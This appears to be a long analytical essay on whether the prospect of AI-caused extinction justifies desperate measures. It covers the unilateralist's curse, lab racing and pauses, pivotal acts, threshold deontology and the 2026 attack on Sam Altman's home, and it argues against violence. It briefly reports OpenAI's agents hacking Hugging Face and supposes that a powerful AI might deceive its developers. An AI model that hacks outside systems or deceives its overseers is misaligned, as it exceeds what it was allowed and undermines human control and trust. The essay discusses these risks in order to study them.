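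The advice is sound in card games because players can count their outs. A poker player who needs one more heart may know that 9 of the 47 cards she can't see are hearts, so the next card has a 19 percent chance of saving her. Commenters on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that outs become very hard to identify in games only slightly more complicated. They added that if the next few turns being less devastating than expected is one of the outs, ordinary good play is usually better than preparing for one particular card.

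Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find and said he knew of none. He was working on things an out might require, and sometimes looking for new ones. A commenter who preferred the "dignity" framing compared it to tidying a program's code when nobody knows where the bugs are. Ladish's work sounds much more like this tidying than like waiting for a lucky card.

Yudkowsky's change of emphasis shows how easily people overlook outs. In 2022 he wrote that the problem was not primarily a political problem of getting people to listen, but MIRI now places its hopes in politics. Anyone who listed outs from that 2022 post would probably have missed the one he now relies on.

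The slogan can also distract people from how small an out is. A drastic measure that adds 2 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival might justify great sacrifices that one adding 0.02 points might not, even if nobody can find anything better.

People still use Ladish's phrase to defend long shots. *FAQ*, an essay from August 2026, argues for altering the genes of future children so that some grow up clever enough to deal with the danger from AI. The author advises against pursuing easy gains that don't raise the chance of overall success, and concedes that the project is almost useless if an AI able to take over the world arrives within 15 years.

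The essay calculates how much making the world safe sooner would help if AI takes longer to arrive. Suppose such an AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived is then 13 percent after 40 years and 8 percent after 50, so making the world safe after 40 years instead of 50 adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of survival. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, it adds about 1 point.

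This is a legitimate way to plan for an unlikely future, because the author multiplies the benefit by its probability instead of assuming that AI will be slow. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. If the cleverer generation had only a one-in-five chance of making the world safe, the gains would fall to 1 point and 0.2 points. If the yearly chance of a dangerous AI were 30 percent, closer to Jurkovic's forecast, the gain would be less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

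Whether people should pass up easy gains depends on where humanity is on the success curve. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argues that humanity isn't stuck at the bottom, so every small improvement helps. He suspects that some people place all their hopes in brilliant new ideas partly because they would rather do research than deal with regulators and public relations.

### Working on the hard version

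Alignment researchers face a choice of this kind. If alignment is hard, a capable AI will pursue goals nobody wants unless someone solves deep theoretical problems. If it is easy, improving current methods may be enough. Some people argue for working only on the easy version, because everyone is doomed anyway if the hard version is true.

One researcher answered that projects should be compared by multiplying the probability of each version of the problem by what can be achieved if that version is true. Suppose alignment is 90 percent likely to be hard, and a project would raise the chance of survival in that case from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. The project adds 0.27 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival. A second project that raises the chance from 90 to 92 percent if alignment is easy adds 0.2 points, so the first project is slightly better. If the second project instead raised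 the chance to 95 percent, it would add 0.5 points and be the better choice.

The researcher kept working on the hard version because they thought it was likely enough and a plan for it was promising enough. Several commenters replied that they worked on the easy version because they thought it was true. The argument against betting on an unlikely assumption therefore doesn't apply to them. Another commenter expected progress on the easy version to help with the hard one, but not to be enough by itself.

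### Whether "dignity" means giving up

Many readers thought Yudkowsky was telling them to surrender. One replied that helping humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, and said he doubted he would fight as hard for dignity as for a good future. Others worried that the post would harm some readers psychologically and make it harder to work with people outside the movement.

Yudkowsky had already answered the charge that he was surrendering in the post itself. Accepting certain death and refusing to fight would not raise humanity's log odds, so by his definition it would not be dignified. One defender compared his attitude to that of soldiers who expect to lose a battle but keep fighting until they die. Another thought that people who had come to terms with the danger early would be less likely to panic if a real chance of survival appeared at the last moment.

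The evidence about the post's effect on motivation is anecdotal and mixed. Yudkowsky's pessimism discouraged Ladish's researcher, but two commenters said the post made them decide to work on alignment. The colleague who explained the jokes advised people to try different ways of thinking about the danger and keep whichever helped them work.

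## Many actors who could each gamble for everyone

Premise 6 of the argument from desperation is that nobody else's choices matter. But a danger to everyone frightens many people at once, and several of them may be able to take the same drastic step. If any one of them does, everyone's survival depends on the result.

Suppose that during a pandemic, 20 laboratories each know how to release a vaccine that spreads from person to person. Releasing it would do more harm than good, but nobody can be sure of that in advance. Each laboratory studies the question honestly and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging the release worthwhile. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one laboratory releases it.

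### The unilateralist's curse

When many actors could each take a step alone that affects everyone, the one who most overestimates its value tends to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

In their model, a step has a true value, and each of *N* actors estimates that value with some random error. An actor takes the step if its own estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, each actor has a probability *p* of getting a positive estimate anyway, and the chance that at least one of them acts is

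1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1. A single actor then goes ahead wrongly 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50 percent with four actors and 97 percent with 20.

In the model, the highest estimate decides what happens, and it tends to be too high even though nobody is selfish or biased. The same problem occurs in the optimizer's curse and, in auctions, the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

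In 1859 many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said they could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The model assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If all 20 laboratories relied on the same study, they would tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, they would behave like a single laboratory, and the chance of a mistaken release would fall to 5 percent. But a shared influence can also make every laboratory more likely to act.

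### Despair lowers everyone's bar

When humanity's chance of survival is near zero, a gamble can be worth taking even if it will probably fail. If a frightening forecast convinces 20 actors that the chance is that low, despair makes all of them more willing to gamble at once.

In the model, each of the 20 actors has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rating a step above zero when its true value is about −1.6. If despair leads the actors to accept any step they rate above −0.5, instead of above zero, each one's chance of taking this step rises from 5 to 13 percent, and the chance that at least one of them takes it rises from 64 to 93 percent.

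If extinction really is nearly certain, a lower bar for risky measures is partly justified. But the first actor to try one will probably be unusually pessimistic about humanity's prospects and unusually optimistic about the scheme, and both views are likely to be exaggerated. Actors may also want profit or, if they are political leaders, to stay in office.

### How an actor can correct for the curse

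Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest several ways to do it.

The obvious first step is for the actors to share their information and reasoning before anyone decides. But this can be slow, the actors may not know who the others are, and well-informed people often still disagree. Sharing can also be dangerous, as when the information would help someone build a weapon.

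An actor that can't consult the others can still take their judgment into account by asking what it would believe if it learned that they had all considered the step and declined. Its own decision matters only in that case. Sensible bidders in an auction lower their bids for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, both the true values of possible steps and the errors in estimating them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should take any step it rates above zero. If two actors could each take the step, each should require a rating above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to about 1.

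Actors can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide, or as the paper puts it, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the laboratory with the tallest director decide, reduces the chance of a mistaken release from 64 percent to 5 percent. A majority vote among the 20 laboratories reduces it to less than one in a billion, if their errors really are independent. If they can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if it thinks most of its peers would.

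American microbiologists did something similar in 1974. They agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, they settled on guidelines for resuming it.

The result of a vote depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take a step only because they judged it a bad idea and never acquired the means. This is a serious problem for AI, because the companies that might soon build a superintelligence were founded by people who thought it was worth trying, and researchers who disagree, like Coxon, sometimes leave. A vote among the leading companies would therefore be biased towards building, and it would exclude nearly everyone who might die.

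### When the lone actor is right

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among his peers and followed the result, he would not have leaked them.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right more readily than those who did damage. They add that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included the public. They also concede that the unilateralist's curse may have done good overall in the past, when people were too deferential to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general.

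The arithmetic supports the critics when the step is a good one. If a leak would help and each of 20 insiders has a 5 percent chance of realising it, someone leaks 64 percent of the time when they all follow their own judgement, and practically never when they defer to the majority. So deference makes most sense when a mistaken step would do far more harm than a missed opportunity. A mistaken warning seldom does that much harm, because other people can examine it and reject it, whereas they can't recall a virus once it is released. Someone who suspects that everyone is about to die therefore has a much better case for speaking out alone than for gambling alone, and the case for violence is weaker still.

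The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree, because a single actor can then block something good. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed dead. If 20 governments all have to ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 64 percent of the time. If 15 ratifications are enough, it fails about once in 3,000 times, although up to five countries may then remain outside it.

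### Building it first because someone will

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

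AI developers who carry on because they think a competitor will build a superintelligence anyway, as Coxon described, are reasoning as Rotblat first did. The argument makes each company's own contribution to the danger look small, and the more rivals it has, the smaller that contribution looks. Suppose five companies each run an independent 10 percent risk of killing everyone. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance of disaster is 41 percent. Any one of the five can say that the other four already create a 34 percent risk and that its own work adds only about 7 points. With 20 rivals, it would add about 1 point.

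When several companies each gamble with extinction, every additional gamble can raise the total risk, because a single failure ends everything. An investor who spreads money over five risky companies is safer, by contrast, because one bankruptcy leaves the other four investments intact. If five companies each took a 10 percent risk of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 41 percent if the risks were independent. The risks may overlap, for instance if all five companies use the same flawed training method, and then the total would be between 10 and 41 percent.

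A careful company can reply that it would be replacing a more dangerous rival. Suppose the rival's system would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and the careful company's a 20 percent chance. If the careful company finishes first and this stops the rival from building, the risk falls from 50 to 20 percent. If the rival builds anyway, humanity has to survive both systems, and the risk rises to 60 percent. Racing therefore helps only if finishing first has more than a 25 percent chance of stopping the rival. If the race also makes both companies hurry, raising the careful company's risk to 30 percent and the rival's to 60, that chance must be better than even.

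Scott Alexander set off a long argument about this in the autumn of 2026 with a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies stay ahead, stop at the brink and use their lead to make one system safe. He argues that humanity would lose that chance if these companies all quit now.

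Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is equivalent to an openly domineering plan, since the argument for both is that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and we should therefore build it first. He asked what happens if every side is just as convinced that it is right. Alexander answered, in a passage Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one.

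Buterin's objection is strong because Plan C depends so much on guesses about other people. A company has to judge correctly that it is more careful than its rivals, that they won't stop, and that it will recognise the brink when it gets there. Mowshowitz nevertheless grants that many of the futures where humanity survives come from Plan C, and considers this Alexander's best point. He doubts that a few more resignations and warnings would ruin the plan.

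Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects this description of his own strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the "race to the top" he advocates means showing that responsible practices are possible so that competitors copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

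### Pivotal acts

A careful company that wins the race still has to keep everyone else from building something dangerous. Some people therefore hope for a pivotal act, one group's decisive move to end the danger. Yudkowsky's standard example is to have an AI "burn all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train AI systems. He argues that no mild version exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop a rival from destroying the world a year later.

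The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that so much power is unsafe, and concludes that no company should seek it for this purpose. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that planning a pivotal act does harm years before anyone could carry one out. A company that means to disable its competitors by force has to hire people who will tolerate that. Other institutions will distrust it, and its staff will suspect one another of disloyalty. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they will hurry and take more risks. If the company does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can interfere, even though the AI might be deceiving it.

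Critch also argues that even if one unsafe project anywhere could kill everyone, it doesn't follow that the first company with a safe AI must shut down the others by itself. Long before that point, the company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He thinks humanity should have ways to destroy a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones to develop them.

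Defenders of pivotal acts say that Critch takes the hard part for granted. One commenter doubted that anyone could persuade the United Nations or other institutions to act, and wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Two months later, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* described an outcome that many states and companies could bring about in stages, by making the internet far more secure and installing devices that could disable any computers running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague.

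Yudkowsky is right that a joint effort could be just as coercive. But it is less prone to the unilateralist's curse, because several institutions would have to be convinced that the danger was real and the remedy was sound. If five companies each planned a pivotal act, the first to try would probably be the one that most overrated its own AI.

Events in 2026 also partly support Critch's guess that alarming demonstrations would change minds. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

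### Slowing down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that any company would lose too much by slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down than if both raced. Whether AI companies are in one depends on how dangerous racing is.

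Suppose two companies each value an outcome by multiplying humanity's chance of survival by their own market share. If both slow down, humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival and each company gets half the market, so the outcome is worth 0.40 to each. If only one races, it gets 90 percent of the market. If both race, they split the market equally. In the milder case below, humanity's chance of survival is 50 percent if one company races and 40 percent if both do. In the graver case, those chances are 30 and 20 percent.

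| What the company does | Milder danger | Graver danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slows, and so does its rival | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Races while its rival slows | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Slows while its rival races | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The milder danger produces a prisoner's dilemma. Under the graver danger, each company prefers to slow down if its rival does too, because winning most of the market is worth little if everyone will probably die. Both companies then want the same agreement, but neither is sure the other will keep it. People who despair of the technology may therefore be too pessimistic about cooperation.

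More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. They say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. His article *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the safety advocate Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car.

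In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could supply the missing assurance, and Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its rivals did. Because the steps needn't happen in strict order, one reluctant government couldn't block all of them. Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when AI systems were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now expects that an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

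In November, Anthropic CEO Amodei outlined a law that would bar companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will meanwhile observe its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

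The voluntary commitment to wait 14 days left the mathematician Olle Häggström nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models remain before nobody can stop them. Six 14-day waits would then give humanity 84 more days, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both figures are upper limits, since a company could keep working with its older models during each wait. The voluntary commitment is therefore far too short to do what Amodei wants a slowdown to do, so such a slowdown depends on whether the longer wait becomes law.

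Other critics distrust Anthropic itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's attack on commercial racing but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Scientific American reports that sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy. A law enforced by a public agency would partly answer this objection, but not if the companies wrote it to suit themselves.

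Häggström himself thinks anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay it unconditionally. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the start-up Mechanize, gives the usual case against stopping alone. Safety measures take time and money that only a company with a lead can spare, and if the leaders paused, less careful companies would catch up. Amodei and others also worry about losing AI's benefits. But Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people would not forget about such a useful technology.

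*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a middle course between stopping for good and waiting for everyone. One leading company would publicly halt its work on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no one followed. Irving doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. A company with a six-month lead that paused for two months would still be four months ahead if its rivals ignored it. It would also have tested the belief behind its whole case for racing, that its rivals would never stop.

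## Lies, law-breaking and force in an extreme emergency

A plan could raise humanity's chance of survival and still require someone to lie, break the law or kill. Premise 7 of the argument from desperation is that no moral limit applies to such a plan. Many people who accept moral limits in ordinary life would make exceptions if enough lives were at stake, and extinction would kill everyone.

### When rules give way

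Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that the hard case for them is when obeying a moral rule leads to disaster. Suppose a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Absolutists would still forbid the torture. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which applies literally when the threat is extinction.

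Threshold deontologists think people should follow moral rules until the consequences of doing so become terrible enough, and should then judge acts by their consequences. One of them might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand. In the sliding-scale version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Likewise, trespassing during a protest would take much less to justify than burning down a building.

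In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) reports Larry Alexander's worry that the thresholds at which moral rules give way are arbitrary, and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. It is hard to explain why the limit should be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. And if the limit is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, someone could put one more person in danger and then be allowed to kill an innocent person to save them all. Similarly, if lying is permissible only when extinction is nearly certain, a campaigner who wants to lie has a motive to keep their estimate near certainty.

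The probability of preventing extinction matters much more here than the exact threshold, because 8 billion lives would exceed any plausible one. Suppose a rule may be broken to save 1,000 lives, and a small chance of saving many people counts the same as saving a few for certain. Then a one in 8 million chance of preventing extinction is enough to permit breaking the rule, and people could claim a chance that large for almost any crime. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum argues that deontologists should reject this kind of multiplication. Someone who can't know that torture will reveal a bomb's location is choosing whether to torture a person in the hope of preventing a million deaths, not choosing between one person's pain and those deaths.

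Thresholds can also apply to people's freedom to put their own interests first. Ordinarily nobody has to give up a career to help strangers, but they may have to when the alternative is terrible enough. So an emergency may require people to risk their own money and careers long before it allows them to harm anyone else. Coxon gave up his own job when he resigned from Anthropic. A hunger strike endangers only the striker, who can stop at any time. Open civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law publicly and accept the punishment, is more like these than like sabotage, because it deceives nobody and the protesters bear most of the harm.

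Some philosophers have tried to avoid the question. Elizabeth Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider breaking moral rules to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams thought situations of moral horror lie beyond morality, and that people in them simply act. Neither view is much help to someone who expects extinction within a decade, because that person has years to plan and will certainly think about whether to break the rules.

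### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political theorist Michael Walzer calls the equivalent threshold for states a "supreme emergency". He argues that a state facing one may ignore the usual rules of war, including the ban on attacking civilians. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists his conditions. The state must be the victim of aggression, it must be about to lose, and defeat must be catastrophic, with extreme and widespread violations of basic human rights. The usual example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. Walzer thought the emergency excused the bombing only while Britain was close to defeat, but most of the victims were killed after that.

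Primoratz points out in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just-war theorists allow no exceptions to the protection of civilians. Others accuse Walzer of contradicting his own criticisms of utilitarianism and terrorism. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends him by arguing that his exception is very narrow, since it permits attacking civilians only when this is necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. But *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if such emergencies exist, every situation that justifies going to war ought to be one, which would make the exception available in any just war.

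*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether an enemy could also claim a supreme emergency. This is a serious problem in the debate about AI, because each side could excuse its actions by citing a forecast that the other rejects. A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone could claim a supreme emergency against the companies, and someone who expects AI to cure ageing could claim one against the campaigners, because people would keep dying during any delay.

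Extinction meets Walzer's condition about catastrophe, but the other conditions are harder to meet. AI companies may be reckless, but they are not attacking anyone, and their staff would die with everyone else. People who work on the danger disagree about how near it is, and many think laws could still prevent it. Walzer also wrote the exception for political communities facing destruction, and he refused to excuse terrorism by private groups.

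### A reasonable chance of success

Just-war theory traditionally requires, among other things, that a state have a just cause and a reasonable chance of success before it goes to war. The second condition is meant to stop leaders from having people killed for nothing. It is hardest to meet for someone who believes nothing will work.

Suppose an engineer thinks humanity has a 1 percent chance of survival and that a violent act would raise it to 1.5 percent. By her own estimate, the act has a one in 200 chance of preventing extinction, but it would certainly harm its victims. If she thought instead that the act would probably work, she would have to explain why it would avoid the obstacles that made her despair of everything else, which is harder the more hopeless she thinks the situation is.

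She could reply that what counts as a reasonable chance should depend on the stakes. A dying patient may reasonably accept an operation that works one time in twenty. But the patient chooses to risk her own life, whereas the victims of a violent act have not consented.

The Warsaw Ghetto uprising of 1943 is a better counterexample. The fighters knew they had almost no chance of defeating the German army, but few people think they were wrong to fight. They were resisting people who had come to kill them, no court or election could help, and most of them expected to die anyway. The uprising shows that force can be justified without much hope of victory. It doesn't support force against people who may be wrong about a technology, in countries where their opponents can still vote, sue, strike and campaign.

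### Honesty when hope is scarce

Yudkowsky's 2022 post about dying with dignity gave two main reasons for keeping one's ethics when everyone seems about to die. The first was that it makes no sense to break a moral rule for a plan that will fail, though he allowed that people might argue about breaking one if doing so would really save the world. Because he expected every such plan to fail, he described himself as a relatively safe person to be near while the world was ending.

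Yudkowsky thought people misjudge these plans because they count only the most obvious consequences. Someone who thinks of robbing a bank to help the poor can easily picture poor people with more money, but may forget the chance of arrest, the harm to their cause's reputation, and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. He advised anyone who doesn't think of such consequences unprompted to stop calculating and rely on an ordinary sense of right and wrong.

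His second reason was that people will need trust if some unexpected hope appears, and nobody will have reason to believe those who have been lying. Suppose a campaign hides how bad the odds are so that donors keep giving, and the money raises humanity's chance of survival by half a percentage point. Suppose also that a real remedy has a 5 percent chance of turning up, and that governments would adopt it 50 percent of the time on the advice of honest campaigners but only 20 percent of the time on the advice of known liars. If the lie is exposed, it lowers the chance of survival by 1.5 percentage points, three times what the money added, so the campaign breaks even when the chance of exposure is one in three.

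This argument can't persuade someone who is certain that no remedy will ever be found, because they have no use for trust, but they have no use for the donors' money either.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set an outside gate on fire but injured nobody (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who had allegedly gone from there to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to the federal complaint, he had written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction".

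The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleged in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that the man had travelled to San Francisco to kill the executive. It charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. He also faces state charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco reports in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) that his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

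A few days before the attack, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* called the violence "terrifying, morally wrong, and completely ineffectual". Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

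There is no sign that the attack slowed OpenAI down. Its partial pause later in the year followed the hack of Hugging Face.

### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

Yudkowsky responded to the attack with a long essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), which begins by distinguishing lawful force from unlawful violence. In a well-run state, lawful force comes from a few known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it. For example, a taxpayer knows that nobody will shoot her if she pays. Unlawful violence is frightening because its victims can't predict or avoid it.

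He then argues that unlawful violence can't stop superintelligence, because a ban would have to work everywhere. A superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in California. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut down the company's research, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its share of the chips, since the chipmaker Nvidia already has more customers than it can supply. No researcher holds a vital secret either. If one died just before a breakthrough, someone else would make a different advance a few months later.

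On Yudkowsky's view, partial success achieves less in AI than in many other causes. Campaigners who prevent one coal-fired power station from opening leave the world slightly cooler than it would otherwise have been, but stopping 5 percent of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death.

Certainty about the danger therefore doesn't justify measures that wouldn't prevent it. He says that however sure a parent is that a child has terminal cancer, it makes no sense to start killing puppies, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A treaty might work, by putting the specialised chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

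As one commenter pointed out, the comparison with puppies is too easy, because nobody thinks that puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker probably thinks that AI executives cause the danger. Another commenter suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives into stopping. Yudkowsky's real answer to such a person is that others would take the victims' place. That argument holds up well as long as the rewards for building AI are enormous and many people know how to do it.

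A third commenter objected that closing one leading laboratory might gain months in which to negotiate a treaty, and that local efforts can add up. If Yudkowsky were right that removing one company or researcher achieves almost nothing because others would replace them, lawful local efforts such as Coxon's resignation would be nearly pointless too. But that resignation helped set off a debate in which several executives endorsed a slowdown.

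Another commenter distinguished local efforts that help build a coalition for a worldwide agreement from those that make it harder. Suppose a treaty has a 10 percent chance of succeeding and would raise humanity's chance of survival by 40 percentage points. An attack that makes officials slightly less willing to work with campaigners, and so lowers the treaty's chance to 9 percent, would reduce humanity's chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points. A lawful protest that raises the treaty's chance to 11 percent would add 0.4 points. Both effects occur even if neither action directly stops a data centre.

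### If violence did work

Both of Yudkowsky's arguments depend heavily on the claim that breaking the rules will fail. They are therefore useful against someone who has already decided that anything is permissible, because that person can accept them without accepting a moral limit. But a change in circumstances could undermine them. For example, the argument from replacement would no longer apply to a laboratory that was years ahead of the rest and couldn't be replaced.

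When people asked Yudkowsky whether he would support terrorism if it could stop AI, he denied having said he would and linked to an older essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". Other people in AI safety said outright that trying to murder Altman was evil, for the usual reasons. One commenter understood why long arguments about effectiveness make people nervous, since someone who says only that terrorism wouldn't work sounds as if they might change their mind.

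The older essay argues that human brains are untrustworthy on this question. Evolution shaped people to seize power and to believe sincerely that they were doing it for the good of the group. A person's conclusion that breaking a moral rule would serve the greater good is therefore weak evidence that it would.

Even a fairly reliable judgment that a violent scheme would save the world can be weak evidence that it would. Suppose one such scheme in a thousand would work, and that people approve 90 percent of the schemes that would work and 5 percent of those that would fail. Of every 100,000 schemes, they would approve 90 good ones and 4,995 bad ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the approved schemes would work. People who followed the rule against violence would miss the 90 good schemes but avoid the harm done by the 4,995 bad ones.

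This is a better argument than the one about puppies because it still applies to a scheme that looks certain to succeed. It doesn't settle what someone should do if they really knew that a crime would save everyone. Absolutists would still refuse to commit it, and most threshold deontologists would allow it. But nobody planning an attack has that knowledge, and anyone who feels sure they do should first doubt their own judgement.

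The state's judgement can be bad as well. A Russian commenter found the distinction between lawful and unlawful force unintuitive, because in Russia the laws are written so that everyone breaks them and the government can punish whomever it likes. Another commenter cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought the king because it said he was breaking the rules. Legal force is only as predictable as the government that uses it, which is a good reason to want courts and inspectors involved in any ban on AI. But private violence would be even less predictable.

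### Revolutions and protests

Yudkowsky also writes in the essay that civil movements with nonviolent doctrines are more successful, especially in states with functioning police. He cites no figures, and commenters asked for them.

The best-known figures comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the difference mainly to participation. The average nonviolent campaign attracted about 200,000 people, four times as many as the average violent one, because people can join a strike or a march without training, weapons or a willingness to kill.

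The 26 percent success rate for violent campaigns comes mostly from guerrilla armies and large insurgencies, each fighting one government. A lone attacker would not have qualified for the study, though some would-be attackers might find the rate encouraging because it is far better than the odds they give humanity. A campaign against superintelligence would also have to succeed in several countries. If it had to win independently in five, then at the study's rates a nonviolent campaign would have a 4 percent chance and a violent one about 0.1 percent.

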